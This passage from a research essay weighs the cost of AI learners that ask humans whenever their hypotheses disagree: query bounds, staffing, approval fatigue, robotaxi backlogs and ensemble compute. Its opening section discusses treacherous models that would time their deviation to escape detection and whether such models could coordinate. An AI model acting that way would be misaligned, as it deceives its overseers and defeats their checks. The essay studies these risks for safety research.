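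Christiano thought that competent planners would avoid a crowded moment for selfish reasons. If many models deviate at once, the learner will almost certainly notice the disagreement and ask, so a model would do better to choose a moment when discovery is less likely. Cohen compared the situation to a price war, in which firms compete away their profits though all would prefer not to. Christiano changed the analogy to firms choosing among many countries. If one market is too crowded for anyone to profit, some will go elsewhere.

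He also gave a rough lower limit on the damage. Suppose the developer is willing to ask a billion questions and there are a billion competent treacherous models. Then the developer suffers at least as much damage as the billionth-best opportunity for treachery would cause. If the damage were smaller, some model would have failed to use a better opportunity.

Cohen replied that the models have to commit to their predictions before the learner decides whether to query. The learner doesn't have to guess which billion moments are the most dangerous, because a model triggers a query when it deviates from the others. If α is low enough, a treacherous model can only shift probabilities slightly, or wait in case the operators raise α once they are tired of answering. He therefore cared about the long-run share of decisions that need a query rather than the total number of queries. On his account,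 safety depends on people continuing to answer for as long as the learner runs.

Hubinger asked why the deceptive models couldn't coordinate. Cohen answered that they act only once and never interact. If two of them cooperated, a third that didn't would benefit just as much, so cooperating would bring no advantage. Hubinger replied that the hypothesis space also contains cooperative models, whether or not their strategy is sensible. Cohen agreed, but thought that a model with hard-coded cooperation would need a longer description and so would have less weight.

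Another commenter suggested that the models might not need to coordinate if their goals overlapped. A deceptive model might rather let another deceptive model take control than have the operators shut down the experiment. Cohen expected few models to reason this way, because a world run by another model with random goals would probably be worth about as little to them as one run by people. Nobody in this part of the discussion had evidence from a trained system.

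### Learning without guessing

Learning theorists studied a very similar problem years earlier, without treacherous hypotheses. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines a learner that must either give an accurate answer or say "I don't know". One inaccurate answer makes the run a failure, and the learner must keep the probability of failure below a chosen limit. An adversary picks the questions, and after each "I don't know" the learner sees the correct answer or a noisy version of it.

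Their simplest general method is to keep every hypothesis that fits the answers so far, answer when all of them agree, and otherwise ask. Each query eliminates at least one hypothesis, so a learner with |H| hypotheses asks at most |H| − 1 times. In their example, a bar has n regular customers. One of them starts a fight whenever he is there, unless a certain peacemaker is there too. With 20 customers, there are 1,048,576 possible groups, and a learner that memorised the outcome for each group might need to see all of them. But there are only 380 ways to choose the troublemaker and the peacemaker, so the method above needs at most 379 queries.

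Some infinite classes of hypotheses require even fewer questions. Suppose the answer is a weighted sum of d known features, with unknown weights. Once the learner has seen the answers for two inputs, it can work out the answer for any input whose features are the sum or difference of theirs, without knowing the weights. It needs to ask only when an input's features are not a linear combination of those of earlier inputs, which can happen at most d times.

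Random noise greatly increases the number of queries needed. The best method that Li and colleagues cite for noisy weighted sums needs on the order of d³/e⁴ queries, ignoring logarithmic factors, where e is the permitted error. Learning even one unknown probability takes many queries. If a clerk approves a certain kind of invoice at random with a fixed probability, Li and colleagues' method needs 738 answers to estimate that probability to within five percentage points with 95 percent confidence.

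For other simple classes, the number of queries is exponential. Suppose the form has n boxes and the clerk approves an invoice only if certain boxes are ticked. A learner that guesses "refuse" when unsure makes at most n + 1 mistakes, but one that isn't allowed to guess may need on the order of 2 to the power of n/2 queries. With 40 boxes, that is at most 41 mistakes compared with about a million queries.

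Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010), in *Trading off Mistakes and Don’t-Know Predictions*, give an even starker case, in which exactly one of 2ⁿ inputs has the answer "yes". A learner that always guesses "no" makes one mistake and then knows the whole rule. A learner that must never make a mistake has to ask about every new input until it finds the "yes", which might take 2ⁿ − 1 queries. They also show that the |H| − 1 limit is exact if, for every group of two or more hypotheses, there is an input on which all but one agree, as in Christiano's example. Even a simple spending limit meets this condition. If the limit is one of a million possible amounts and each new invoice is just high enough that only one remaining hypothesis would approve it, the learner may have to ask 999,999 times.

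| What the learner has to discover | Most queries, if it can't make mistakes | Most mistakes, if it can't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of d features, with exact answers | d | d |
| A point in d dimensions, from exact distances | d + 1 | d + 1 |
| One spending limit out of 2ⁿ | 2ⁿ − 1 | n |
| One special input out of 2ⁿ | 2ⁿ − 1 | 1 |
| Which of n boxes must be ticked | at least about 2^(n/2) | n + 1 |

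As with the special input, a treacherous hypothesis matches the true hypothesis everywhere except at one moment. Any class that contains the rule "do what she does, except on this input" for every possible input will require exponentially many queries in the worst case. The linear-time programs that Cohen and colleagues suggest as hypotheses include such rules, and a large enough neural network can represent them too. For classes this rich, the number of queries can stay small only if the prior gives little weight to these hypotheses or if many of them err on the same inputs.

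### Trading queries for mistakes

If the learner is allowed even one mistake, it needs far fewer queries. Sayedi and colleagues' method compares how many hypotheses predict each answer. Suppose there are a million hypotheses. If at least 1,000 disagree with the majority, the learner asks, and the answer eliminates at least 1,000. If fewer than 1,000 disagree, it goes with the majority. If the majority is wrong, fewer than 1,000 hypotheses remain, and the learner can finish without guessing again. It therefore asks at most about 2,000 times in total. A refinement reduces this to about 1,414.

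With k permitted mistakes, the limit on queries is (k + 1) × |H|^(1/(k+1)). The problem is equivalent to a well-known puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall, where each extra egg saves a great many drops. For a million hypotheses, the limits are:

| Mistakes allowed | Most queries |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 1,414 |
| 2 | 300 |
| 3 | 126 |
| 20 | 0 |

This trade is attractive when mistakes do little harm, as in film recommendation, but it doesn't help if the one permitted mistake might be the moment when a treacherous hypothesis acts. Kosoy's learner makes a related trade by also overruling small minorities of hypotheses, but it tries to allow only harmless mistakes. It therefore needs the limit ε, and its safety depends on that limit being right. Sayedi and colleagues also assume that the learner is told the correct answer after every decision, so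 it always discovers its mistakes.

### When the questions come in a kinder order

These worst cases assume an adversary who chooses the order of the inputs. If the million-limit clerk instead receives invoices for random amounts, the learner needs to ask only when an amount falls between the highest one she has approved and the lowest one she has refused. That gap shrinks quickly, so over a million random invoices the learner would ask fewer than 30 times on average.

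*Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) generalizes this contrast. For inputs in any order, its bound on the number of queries grows with the eluder dimension of the hypothesis class. This is the length of the longest sequence of inputs in which, at every step, some hypothesis nearly matches the truth on all the earlier inputs but clearly differs on the new one. The eluder dimension is at most |H| − 1 for a finite class H, and it grows in proportion to d for weighted sums of d features. If the inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution, a smaller quantity can replace it in the bound.

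A lower bound shows that some dependence of this kind is unavoidable. One example has 1,000 hypotheses and a million decisions. On some version of the problem, any learner that asks fewer than 1,000 questions can expect to make at least 1,000 more mistakes than the expert's best policy. Sekhari and colleagues also count the decisions on which the expert is nearly undecided, because the learner may have to ask about all of them.

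A learner that asks questions can also need far less data than one that only imitates recordings. When the expert's advice is noisy, the number of recordings an imitator needs for some tasks of H steps grows as 2^H. A learner that can ask at the right moments avoids this growth. On a small simulated task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, a learner that chose when to ask matched learners that always asked, while making far fewer queries.

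All of these limits assume that the expert's behaviour fits one of the hypotheses. Li and Zhang (2022), in *On Efficient Online Imitation Learning via Classification*, drop that assumption and compare the learner with the best policy in its class. Their method needs on the order of 1/e² answers to bring the average shortfall per round down to e, though a low average does not rule out a single disaster. For an e of 0.01, the method needs about 10,000 answers, ignoring constants.

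*Samplability makes learning easier* (2025) gives a reason to think that the worst cases exaggerate the problem. It describes a class in which an adversary with unlimited computing power can force 2ⁿ/2 mistakes (about 550 billion when n is 40), while an adversary of size s can force only about s × log s. If real-world inputs are generated with limited computation, learning might be much easier than the general theory suggests. But the result limits mistakes, not queries, and the learner that achieves it answers "no" to almost every unfamiliar input, which is a guess that a cautious learner can't make.

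### Asking for help when mistakes are permanent

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study a learner whose every decision has some probability of avoiding catastrophe. The learner tries to maximise the product of these probabilities over the whole run. A learner with a 99.9 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe on each decision has only a 37 percent chance of surviving 1,000 of them. The learner can ask for help from a mentor, who plays the demonstrator's role, but it gets no other feedback.

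Their general result is that, in the worst case, any learner either keeps asking at a steady rate forever or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor would always avoid one. The positive result requires the mentor's policy to come from a class that is learnable in the ordinary sense, where mistakes are recoverable. A finite Littlestone dimension, the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible guesser, is sufficient. A finite VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way, is also sufficient if the adversary can't concentrate the inputs too narrowly. Under either condition, the share of decisions that need a query falls to zero as the run gets longer, and so does the learner's extra risk of catastrophe over the whole run.

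The learner also needs a rule for when to rely on the mentor's past answers. Plaut and colleagues assume local generalization: if the mentor took some action on a similar input, taking that action now is nearly as safe as doing what the mentor would do now. This assumption largely protects the learner from treacherous hypotheses. Suppose one implies that the learner should respond to the next invoice by wiring the company's savings abroad, even though the invoice is nearly identical to a thousand ordinary ones. The learner can ignore that hypothesis and do what the mentor did before.

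But small differences sometimes matter a great deal. If two invoices differ by one digit in the bank account number, one may be routine and the other fraudulent. The assumption holds only if some description of the inputs puts those two invoices far apart. Plaut and colleagues reply that the description only has to exist, and the learner doesn't need to know it. They also avoid the Bayesian calculation, which they consider hard to carry out in complex environments.

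In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend the approach to environments where each action affects what happens next and some can't be undone. The number of queries and the gap between the learner's total reward and its benchmark both grow more slowly than the number of decisions. They say this may be the first proof that an agent can earn high reward and become self-sufficient in an unknown, high-stakes environment that never resets. Like the theorem of Cohen and colleagues, the result describes behavior over long runs.

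A learner can do without a mentor only in easier settings. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies a learner that can decline to act for a guaranteed reward of zero, while acting might lose it any amount of reward. If every input is far from anything the learner has seen, it cannot explore safely, and no method can learn when acting is better than declining. If inputs are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, it can learn, but its shortfall in reward grows exponentially with the number of dimensions needed to describe an input. Plaut describes the guarantee as most meaningful for problems with few dimensions, which would exclude most of the tasks people use deep learning for.

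## What asking costs when people have to answer

The query bounds apply to ideal learners. A developer also has to build a system that sends queries at the right moments, and pay people who can answer them correctly and in time.

### Whether trained systems ask at the right moments

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested an agent that had learned the wrong goal. The agent played CoinRun, a video game in which a character earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing otherwise. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level, so "run right" and "get the coin" were the same goal. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often jumped over it and kept running right, a failure known as goal misgeneralisation.

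The agent could ask a mentor for its next move at any step. The mentor was a second agent that had trained with the coin in random places. The researchers tried seven signals for when to ask, running each experiment on 1,000 levels. Five signals measured how unsure the agent was about its next action, for instance by whether its most likely action had an unusually low probability. The other two came from a separate anomaly detector, applied to either the screen or the agent's internal representation of it. By changing the threshold that triggered a request, the researchers could vary how often the agent asked, from almost never to almost every step.

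Using any of the signals to decide when to ask beat never asking, even when the agent asked very rarely. But asking at random clearly beat all five action signals at the same query rate, and did about as well as the anomaly detector. With the action signals, the agent mostly asked at the far right wall, after it had missed the coin. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random asking did well because it brought help earlier.

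To see how much better asking could get, they trained two more policies directly on the test levels, which a developer normally couldn't do. Both beat every other method, including the mentor playing alone. The policy that saw the screen asked on 11.4 percent of steps while the coin was there and never when it was absent. The policy that saw only the agent's internal representation asked near ledges, and asked less often when the coin was there (6.1 percent of steps) than when it wasn't (13.4 percent). This is probably because the agent's network doesn't represent the coin at all.

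A multi-hypothesis learner would fail in the same way if all its hypotheses amounted to "run right", because they would still agree when the coin appeared.

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods in 19 simulated environments, including mazes, video games and robot-arm tasks. Its score penalized the agent for each step on which an expert took over, and combined results across a range of penalties. No method came first in more than three environments. Asking at random, with a probability chosen in advance by simulation, again beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. In 10 of the 19, a policy trained with access to the test conditions did much better than the best practical method. The experts were programs that always answered, for a fixed penalty, so the benchmark doesn't cover tired or busy people.

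Language-model agents can ask questions in plain words, but they don't yet ask them well. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) gives agents programming and database tasks with information missing, and a tool for asking a human about it. On the programming tasks, GPT 5.3 Codex averaged 1.5 questions per task and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 4.7. On the database tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 6.6, which *HiL-Bench* describes as too many. Across both kinds of task, only 40 percent of Claude Opus 4.6's questions addressed a real gap (precision), and it asked about only 49 percent of the gaps (recall). Given three attempts, it solved 24 percent of the tasks.

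Other designs differ in what triggers a question. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), the model outputs its own uncertainty scores along with each action. The agent in *Requesting Expert Reasoning* (2026) instead calls an expert after more than three failures in a row, where a failure means that a sub-task exceeded its step limit. That works when failures do little harm, but not when a single mistake can't be undone, such as wiring money to the wrong account.

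### Where uncertainty saves human work

Uncertainty estimates can also reduce how much human feedback a developer needs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to predict which response they will prefer. The usual method picks the pairs without considering which preferences the reward model can already predict, so many comparisons improve it very little.

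*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) used an epistemic neural network in the reward model, which produces a range of plausible rewards instead of a single estimate. The network was an ensemble of 10 small networks on top of a language model. For each prompt, the system generated 100 responses, drew one of the 10 networks at random and took the response it scored highest. It then repeated the draw until it had a different response for comparison, so both responses had some chance of being the best. Ordinary sampling needed 30,000 comparisons to reach a level of performance that this method reached with about a tenth as many.

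*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial by the same Google DeepMind group. The system used a nine-billion-parameter model and an ensemble of 100 small networks, which added less than 5 percent to the model's size. For each prompt, it generated 16 responses and requested a comparison of the pair on which the ensemble disagreed most. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, it matched ordinary training on 200,000. Some of that gain came from updating the model after every batch of answers, which helped a lot even without uncertainty estimates.

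The researchers also project that a million comparisons would match the results of a billion under ordinary training, a 1,000-fold saving. But this projection extends the curve for ordinary training 5,000 times beyond its last data point. Both trials used a larger language model's predictions of human raters' choices in place of the raters themselves. The tenfold saving is good evidence that disagreement can identify useful questions, but not that the saving would be the same with real raters.

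If a comparison takes one minute, cutting 200,000 comparisons to 20,000 saves 3,000 hours of work once. That saving doesn't reduce the time people spend answering a cautious learner's queries, which continue after release.

### A staffing example

Suppose a company runs 30,000 agents around the clock. Each takes one consequential action a minute, asks about 0.1 percent of those actions, and gets an answer that takes a person five minutes. The number of people answering at any moment is

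agents × actions per minute × share of actions queried × minutes per answer

which is 30,000 × 1 × 0.001 × 5, or 150. Together they work 3,600 hours a day, so the 3,000 hours saved on comparisons would cover 20 hours of answers. Filling 150 posts day and night takes about 630 employees on 40-hour weeks, before holidays and sick leave.

| Changed assumption | People answering at any moment |
|---|---|
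| None | 150 |
| One consequential action every 10 minutes | 15 |
| Queries on 0.01 percent of actions | 15 |
| Queries on 1.5 percent of actions | 2,250 |
| Queries on 11.4 percent of actions | 17,100 |
| 30 seconds per answer | 15 |
| 30 minutes per answer | 900 |
| 300,000 agents | 1,500 |

The query rate is the hardest of these numbers to predict. Cohen and colleagues' travel-agency imitator asked on about 1.5 percent of its steps, and the best CoinRun policy asked on 11.4 percent when the coin was present. These are toy problems, but the results suggest 0.1 percent is optimistic for a cautious learner.

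Commercial products may already interrupt people for only about 0.1 percent of actions, without any safety theorem. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, uses a classifier to review its agent's actions. When the classifier blocks an action, it sends the agent an explanation, and the agent can often find a safer way to continue. Cursor says that only about 7 percent of chats are interrupted at least once. If a chat has 70 actions and each affected chat has one interruption, that is one question per thousand actions. Some of Cursor's business customers had previously seen about 40 percent of actions blocked. A cautious learner has to compete with this low rate of interruption, although Cursor's figures don't measure how many harmful actions get through.

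If each person costs $50 an hour, the original 150 people cost $7,500 an hour, or 25 cents per agent-hour. A customer might hardly notice that. The cost per agent-hour rises to $3.75 at a query rate of 1.5 percent and to $28.50 at 11.4 percent, which could be more than the agent itself costs.

The rate may also fall quickly if all the agents share what they learn. Together, 30,000 agents make a million decisions in 33 minutes. A learner that asks with probability 1/√t on decision t, which the theorem of Cohen and colleagues permits, would by then ask on only 0.1 percent of decisions. This is the best argument that human answers needn't make the learner too expensive. However, the theorem concerns one demonstrator, and 150 people will sometimes answer the same question differently. The learner would have to treat those differences as randomness, which takes more queries to learn. Each new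 kind of work could also raise the rate again.

Agents can reduce the load by looking for answers themselves. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model several agents that share one person. Each agent lacks one piece of information, which may or may not be in its records. If the information is there with probability p and each search finds it with probability r when it is there, the chance that the next search succeeds after k failures is

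p × r × (1 − r)ᵏ / (1 − p + p × (1 − r)ᵏ)

With p and r both at one half, the first search has a 25 percent chance of success, the second 17 percent and the third 10 percent. At some point, asking becomes a better option than searching again. An agent with other work may be better off asking early, since it can keep working while it waits for an answer.

Wang and colleagues also prove that no ranking computed agent by agent can always put the questions in the best order, because answering one agent delays the others. Their rule estimates how much the tasks in each pair delay each other. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, it cut total costs by an average of 18 to 31 percent compared with three standard rules for asking. A tenfold error in the query rate would matter much more than that saving. Each person in the staffing example also serves 200 agents, far more than the three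 or four in these simulations.

### Decisions that can't wait

The number of queries can be used to estimate the wages of the people who answer them, but it leaves out the time the system spends waiting. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers more than four kilometres during a five-minute wait. When a decision can't wait that long, the system needs something safe to do in the meantime, and the usual choice is to stop. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that autonomous vehicles generally stop when they are unsure and then ask for remote assistance.

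Stopping is a good default for software handling an invoice that isn't due until next week, but a poor one for a car on a railway crossing or software defending a network against an attack in progress. The harm can also extend beyond the stopped car. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raises the prospect of hundreds of stopped robotaxis becoming obstacles after an earthquake, flood or fire.

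The imitator's guarantee also assumes that the demonstrator answers every query, so it doesn't cover a default action taken when she doesn't answer. Suppose she would never let a payment miss its deadline, but the learner's default is to wait when she takes too long to answer. If the learner asks on the last day while she is away, the payment will be late. The developer would need a separate argument that the default is safe in every situation where it might apply.

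### Answers people can't give reliably

Asking people more questions can make their answers worse. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, by default asks users for permission before it runs commands or changes files. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, these requests lead to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Fatigue is a particular danger for a learner that treats every answer as evidence. In the earlier example of the $80,000 invoice, the clerk's real rule may be the $5,000 limit. If she clicks "approve" without reading, that rule's share of the weight still falls from 11 percent to about 0.13 percent, so the learner becomes more confident about approving the next large invoice and less likely to ask her about it. The imitator's guarantee doesn't help much, because it only compares the learner's behavior with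 hers.

Such lapses are likely in the staffing example. Someone who answers 12 questions an hour gets through 96 in an eight-hour shift. If one question in 10,000 concerns a real disaster, that person sees one about every 104 shifts, or roughly five months of full-time work. Cutting the time per answer from five minutes to 30 seconds would reduce the staff needed by 90 percent, but would leave less time to notice the question about a disaster.

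Some questions are too hard for even an attentive person to answer. A clerk can check an invoice, but few people could quickly judge a thousand-line change to an operating system. In its coverage of Anthropic's future scenarios, The Decoder reported that human code review had already become a bottleneck at the company.

The usual proposal is to give people AI assistance. Asghari and colleagues suggest that a person could check an AI-written reason for preferring one response, and they point to debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides. This should work best where checking an argument is much easier than finding it. It works badly if the assistant shares the learner's blind spot. In CoinRun, an assistant that also failed to represent the coin would give a clear argument for continuing to run right. A persuasive assistant could also make a wrong answer more likely, and the learner would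 treat that answer as the demonstrator's own.

### When everything asks at once

The busiest minute could bring many more questions than the average of 30. A staff of 150 would have no spare capacity, so random fluctuations would make the queue grow without limit. With 162 people, a standard queueing model predicts that a little under a quarter of questions would have to wait, and those would wait 25 seconds on average. That seems comfortable as long as the questions arrive independently.

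Suppose a supplier changes the format of its invoices and 3,000 agents ask about it at once. Ordinary questions already occupy 150 of the 162 people. The other 12 can together answer 2.4 questions a minute, so the extra 3,000 would take them almost 21 hours.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic signals across San Francisco. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm the safest choice. Waymo (2025) said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog. In some cases, the delays added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets. Some stopped robotaxis blocked others. Stanford CIS pointed out that freeing one car might first require moving another, which is difficult if remote assistance handles each car separately.

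Koopman called the jam an "operational management failure" and said it did not appear to be a fault in the cars' software. If he is right, each car could have behaved correctly and together they could still have caused the jam. Christiano raised this problem when he questioned Kosoy's assumption that asking is always safe.

One remedy is to stagger deployment. A developer can release a new model to 300 agents before the other 29,700, so that any confusion produces only a small queue of questions. The developer can also keep some agents on older versions, which may be unsure about different things. During the blackout, Waymo instead staggered the withdrawal of its cars. Smart Cities Dive reported that the company told them to pull over and park, then returned them to depots in waves.

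Staggering works for changes the developer controls, but a blackout affects every car in the city at once, however gradually the company introduced them. Older versions help only if they don't share the uncertainty, and even cars with very different software could all be uncertain about a dark traffic signal.

A person could also answer once for everybody. If all 3,000 agents have the same question about the new invoice format, a single answer could clear the queue in five minutes. Waymo's later update did something similar by giving the whole fleet more context about regional power cuts. But the system has to recognise whether the questions are the same. If one of the 3,000 invoices is a forgery disguised by the new format, the system will use the shared answer to approve it too.

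## What it costs to train and run many models

A cautious learner needs more computation than a standard one because it has to run and update many hypotheses instead of one network.

### Why exact updating is out of reach

Updating three models of a clerk with Bayes' rule takes three multiplications and a rescaling, but the work grows with the number of models. *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009), which builds a practical version of an ideal agent that considers every computable environment, notes that mixing a large class of models directly takes at least one step per model for each observation.

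Cohen and colleagues suggest linear-time programs as hypotheses. About 10³⁰ different programs fit into 100 bits, the space taken up by 12 letters of text. A computer that tested a billion billion of them per second would need 40,000 years for a single update. It couldn't skip the programs that predict badly, because it has to run them to identify them.

For neural networks, every setting of the weights is a hypothesis, so the average over hypotheses becomes an integral:

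P(y | x, data) = ∫ P(y | x, w) × P(w | data) dw

Here x is the input, y is the output and w is the full list of weights. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) points out that no formula gives the value of this integral for a neural network. Trying every setting of the weights is also infeasible. Even if each weight could take only two values, a network with a million weights would have 2 to the power of a million settings, a number with 301,030 digits.

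The usual substitute is an ensemble of M networks, which a developer trains separately from different random starting weights. Each network needs its own training run, its own memory and its own computation for every decision, so all three requirements grow in proportion to M, as *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024) explains. If one training run costs $100 million, ten cost $1 billion. Ten networks can run in parallel, so the customer doesn't have to wait ten times as long for an answer, but each answer still takes ten times as much computation.

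The same paper cites early experiments with 5 to 15 networks, in which five did much better than one and going beyond ten added little. A small ensemble may therefore be enough for a developer who wants better average predictions. A cautious learner may need many more networks, because its safety depends on at least one hypothesis being right when the others are wrong.

### Running one hypothesis or many

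Christiano thinks efficient algorithms will run one hypothesis most of the time. He argued in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* that if Kosoy's learner has to run every treacherous hypothesis with enough weight to matter, each decision takes about ε/δ times as much computation as running a single hypothesis. That factor is 100 in the earlier example of her design, which a rich developer might accept for a few important decisions, but a factor of 2¹⁰⁰ would make even one decision impossible.

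Kosoy agreed that an efficient algorithm wouldn't run every hypothesis, but thought it could consider several plausible ones. Her evidence was that the treacherous hypothesis is itself an efficient algorithm, and it somehow takes account of two hypotheses, itself and the universe it is attacking. Christiano replied that nobody knows how to write such an algorithm. He also thought the treacherous hypothesis had an easier task than the learner, because it only has to cover a short list of hypotheses, while the learner needs a distribution broad enough to include the truth.

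Kosoy answered that the learner doesn't have to find every hypothesis, as long as it doesn't miss the true one. She suggested that a learner that finds one hypothesis may also, in some sense, find any other hypothesis which that hypothesis has found. She couldn't prove this, but if it is true, the compute needed might depend on how many hypotheses are worth considering rather than how many exist.

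Besides training from many random starting points, Kosoy suggested approximating the posterior with a mixture of simpler distributions. Another idea was to train a second network to predict the opposite of each prediction, then compare how long the two networks took to train. That would add a training run to every decision. Kosoy said she was still nowhere near a solution.

### Mixing 10¹⁸¹ models in 11 steps

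The best counterexample to Christiano's argument is context tree weighting, a method for predicting the next bit in a sequence of 0s and 1s. Willems and colleagues published it in 1995, and *Context Tree Switching* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2011) clearly explains how it works.

Suppose 1 means the clerk approved an invoice and 0 means she refused it. In one model, every decision is a toss of the same biased coin. In another, the coin depends on whether the last decision was an approval or a refusal. In a third, it also depends on the decision before that, but only if the last one was a refusal. Each model is a tree that starts with the most recent bit, and each branch either stops or extends one bit further back, up to a maximum depth D.

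If there are N trees with a maximum depth of D − 1, there are N² + 1 with a maximum depth of D, because a tree either stops immediately or splits and continues with any of the N trees on each side. For maximum depths of 0 to 5, the number of trees is 1, 2, 5, 26, 677 and 458,330. At depth 10, it is about 10¹⁸¹.

The method never lists these trees. For each context c, meaning a string of recent bits, it stores one number, W(c). This is the probability that all the trees from that point on, weighted by their priors, gave to the bits that have followed c so far:

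W(c) = ½ × K(c) + ½ × W(0c) × W(1c)

The first term covers the trees that stop at c and use a single coin. K(c) is the probability that a coin with an unknown bias gives to the bits that followed c. After a zeros and b ones, the estimated probability that the next bit is 1 is (b + ½)/(a + b + 1). The second term covers the trees that look one bit further back, where 0c and 1c are the context c with a 0 or a 1 in front. At the maximum depth, the trees can't look further back, so W(c) equals K(c).

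At depth 5, each side of the first split has 677 possible trees, which makes 458,329 pairs. The sum of the products xᵢ × yⱼ over all pairs equals (x₁ + … + x₆₇₇) × (y₁ + … + y₆₇₇), so the method can multiply two stored totals instead of going through the pairs. A new bit changes only the contexts along one path of the tree, so the method applies the formula D + 1 times per bit, which is 11 times for the 10¹⁸¹ trees of depth 10.

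A small example shows that this is ordinary Bayesian updating. With a maximum depth of 1, there are only two trees, each with a prior of ½. Suppose the clerk has just refused an invoice, and her next four decisions are 1, 0, 1, 0, where 1 is an approval and 0 a refusal. The one-coin tree assigns this sequence a probability of 3/128. The two-coin tree uses one coin after a refusal and the other after an approval. She approved both times after a refusal and refused both times after an approval, so each coin assigns its two decisions a probability of 3/8, and the whole sequence has a probability of 9/64, or 18/128. The two-coin tree is now six times as likely as the one-coin tree, so its posterior is 6/7. It assigns the next approval a probability of 5/6, the one-coin tree assigns it ½, and the weighted average is about 79 percent.

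*Bayesian Context Trees* (2020) proves that the recursion computes the exact average over all trees up to the chosen depth, for any number of symbols. Veness and colleagues changed the recursion so that the learner can switch between models over time. Their version covers a strictly larger class of models with the same order of time and memory, and it compressed a standard set of test files consistently better than the original.

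So the number of hypotheses doesn't by itself determine how much computation is needed. These trees are unusual, however, because a tree's prediction for the next bit depends only on where it stops along the current path, and there are only D + 1 places to stop. The 10¹⁸¹ trees therefore make at most 11 different predictions. A cautious learner could easily find the lowest prediction, but it would have very few to compare.

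No comparable recursion is known for large networks. The recursion for trees works because each coin depends only on the bits that followed its own context, so the probability of the whole sequence splits into separate factors. In a neural network, nearly every weight affects nearly every prediction, and changing a weight in one layer changes the input to every later layer, so the learner has no independent parts whose totals it could store and multiply. This interdependence also makes networks useful. A context tree treats two histories alike only if their recent bits match exactly, while a network can learn that two differently worded invoices mean the same thing.

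### The most expensive approximation

If the integral can't be solved, a learner can draw samples from the posterior and average their predictions. Izmailov and colleagues did this as accurately as they could, however much compute it took, using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. This method treats a set of weights as the position of a particle sliding over a landscape shaped by the posterior. If the simulation runs long enough, the positions the particle visits are a fair sample of the posterior.

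Each small movement requires a calculation over the whole training set. For a network that classifies CIFAR-10 images, one sample took 70,248 movements. The researchers ran three simulations and drew 290 samples in each, discarding the first 50. This took as much computation as more than 60 million epochs of standard training, where an epoch is one pass through the data. If an ordinary run takes 200 epochs, that is about 300,000 times as much computation. They used 512 specialised chips for a training set of only 40,960 small images. Each prediction then averaged the outputs from the 720 remaining sets of weights.

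On ordinary test images, the result was more accurate than an ensemble of 50 separately trained networks. It was also somewhat better at recognising images from other datasets as unfamiliar. But on blurred or otherwise corrupted images, it was the least accurate of all the methods, and with heavy corruption a single ordinary network beat it. A better approximation to the posterior therefore doesn't guarantee better predictions in new conditions, where they matter most for a cautious learner.

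Even this calculation may not have reached the true posterior. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) found that the accuracy of the three simulations differed by up to 8 percent on some corruptions, which suggests that they were exploring different regions.

A version that needs less compute uses a small batch of data for each movement and omits a step that corrects errors. Izmailov and colleagues ran it for 10,000 epochs, using about a six-thousandth of the full method's compute, but its samples are biased. Its predictions were about as close to the full method's as an ordinary ensemble's were.

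### Sharing most of the network

Members of an ensemble can share weights. In BatchEnsemble, all members use one large table of weights, and each has its own short lists of multipliers for the rows and columns. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, each extra member adds only 2,000 numbers to the million shared weights. Every member still needs its own pass through the network for each decision, so sharing mainly saves memory. MIMO (multiple-input multiple-output) trains one network to make several predictions in a single pass, but the members must share its capacity. Monte Carlo dropout trains one network and runs it several times with different parts switched off at random.

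*Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) tested all three on image classification. None was more robust to unfamiliar images than a single network with the same accuracy on familiar ones.

Epistemic neural networks share even more. Such a network takes an extra random input, and its answers vary with that input where the data leave room for doubt. The 100 small networks in Asghari and colleagues' trial, which added under 5 percent to the model's size, also take little compute to run, because the language model processes each input only once. But all 100 start from the same internal representation. If that representation leaves out something important, as the CoinRun agent's apparently left out the coin, none of the small networks can recover it.

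Another way to save is to share part of the training. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, trained small language models on text, one character at a time. They trained one model for a while, made copies and then trained each copy on the remaining data in a different order. The copies disagreed less than models with completely separate training. The share of disagreement lost was about

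0.857 × (shared fraction of training)^0.445

This formula makes it possible to compare the savings with the loss for an ensemble of ten:

| Share of training in common | Training cost, in single runs | Disagreement lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0% |
| 10% | 9.1 | 31% |
| 50% | 5.5 | 63% |
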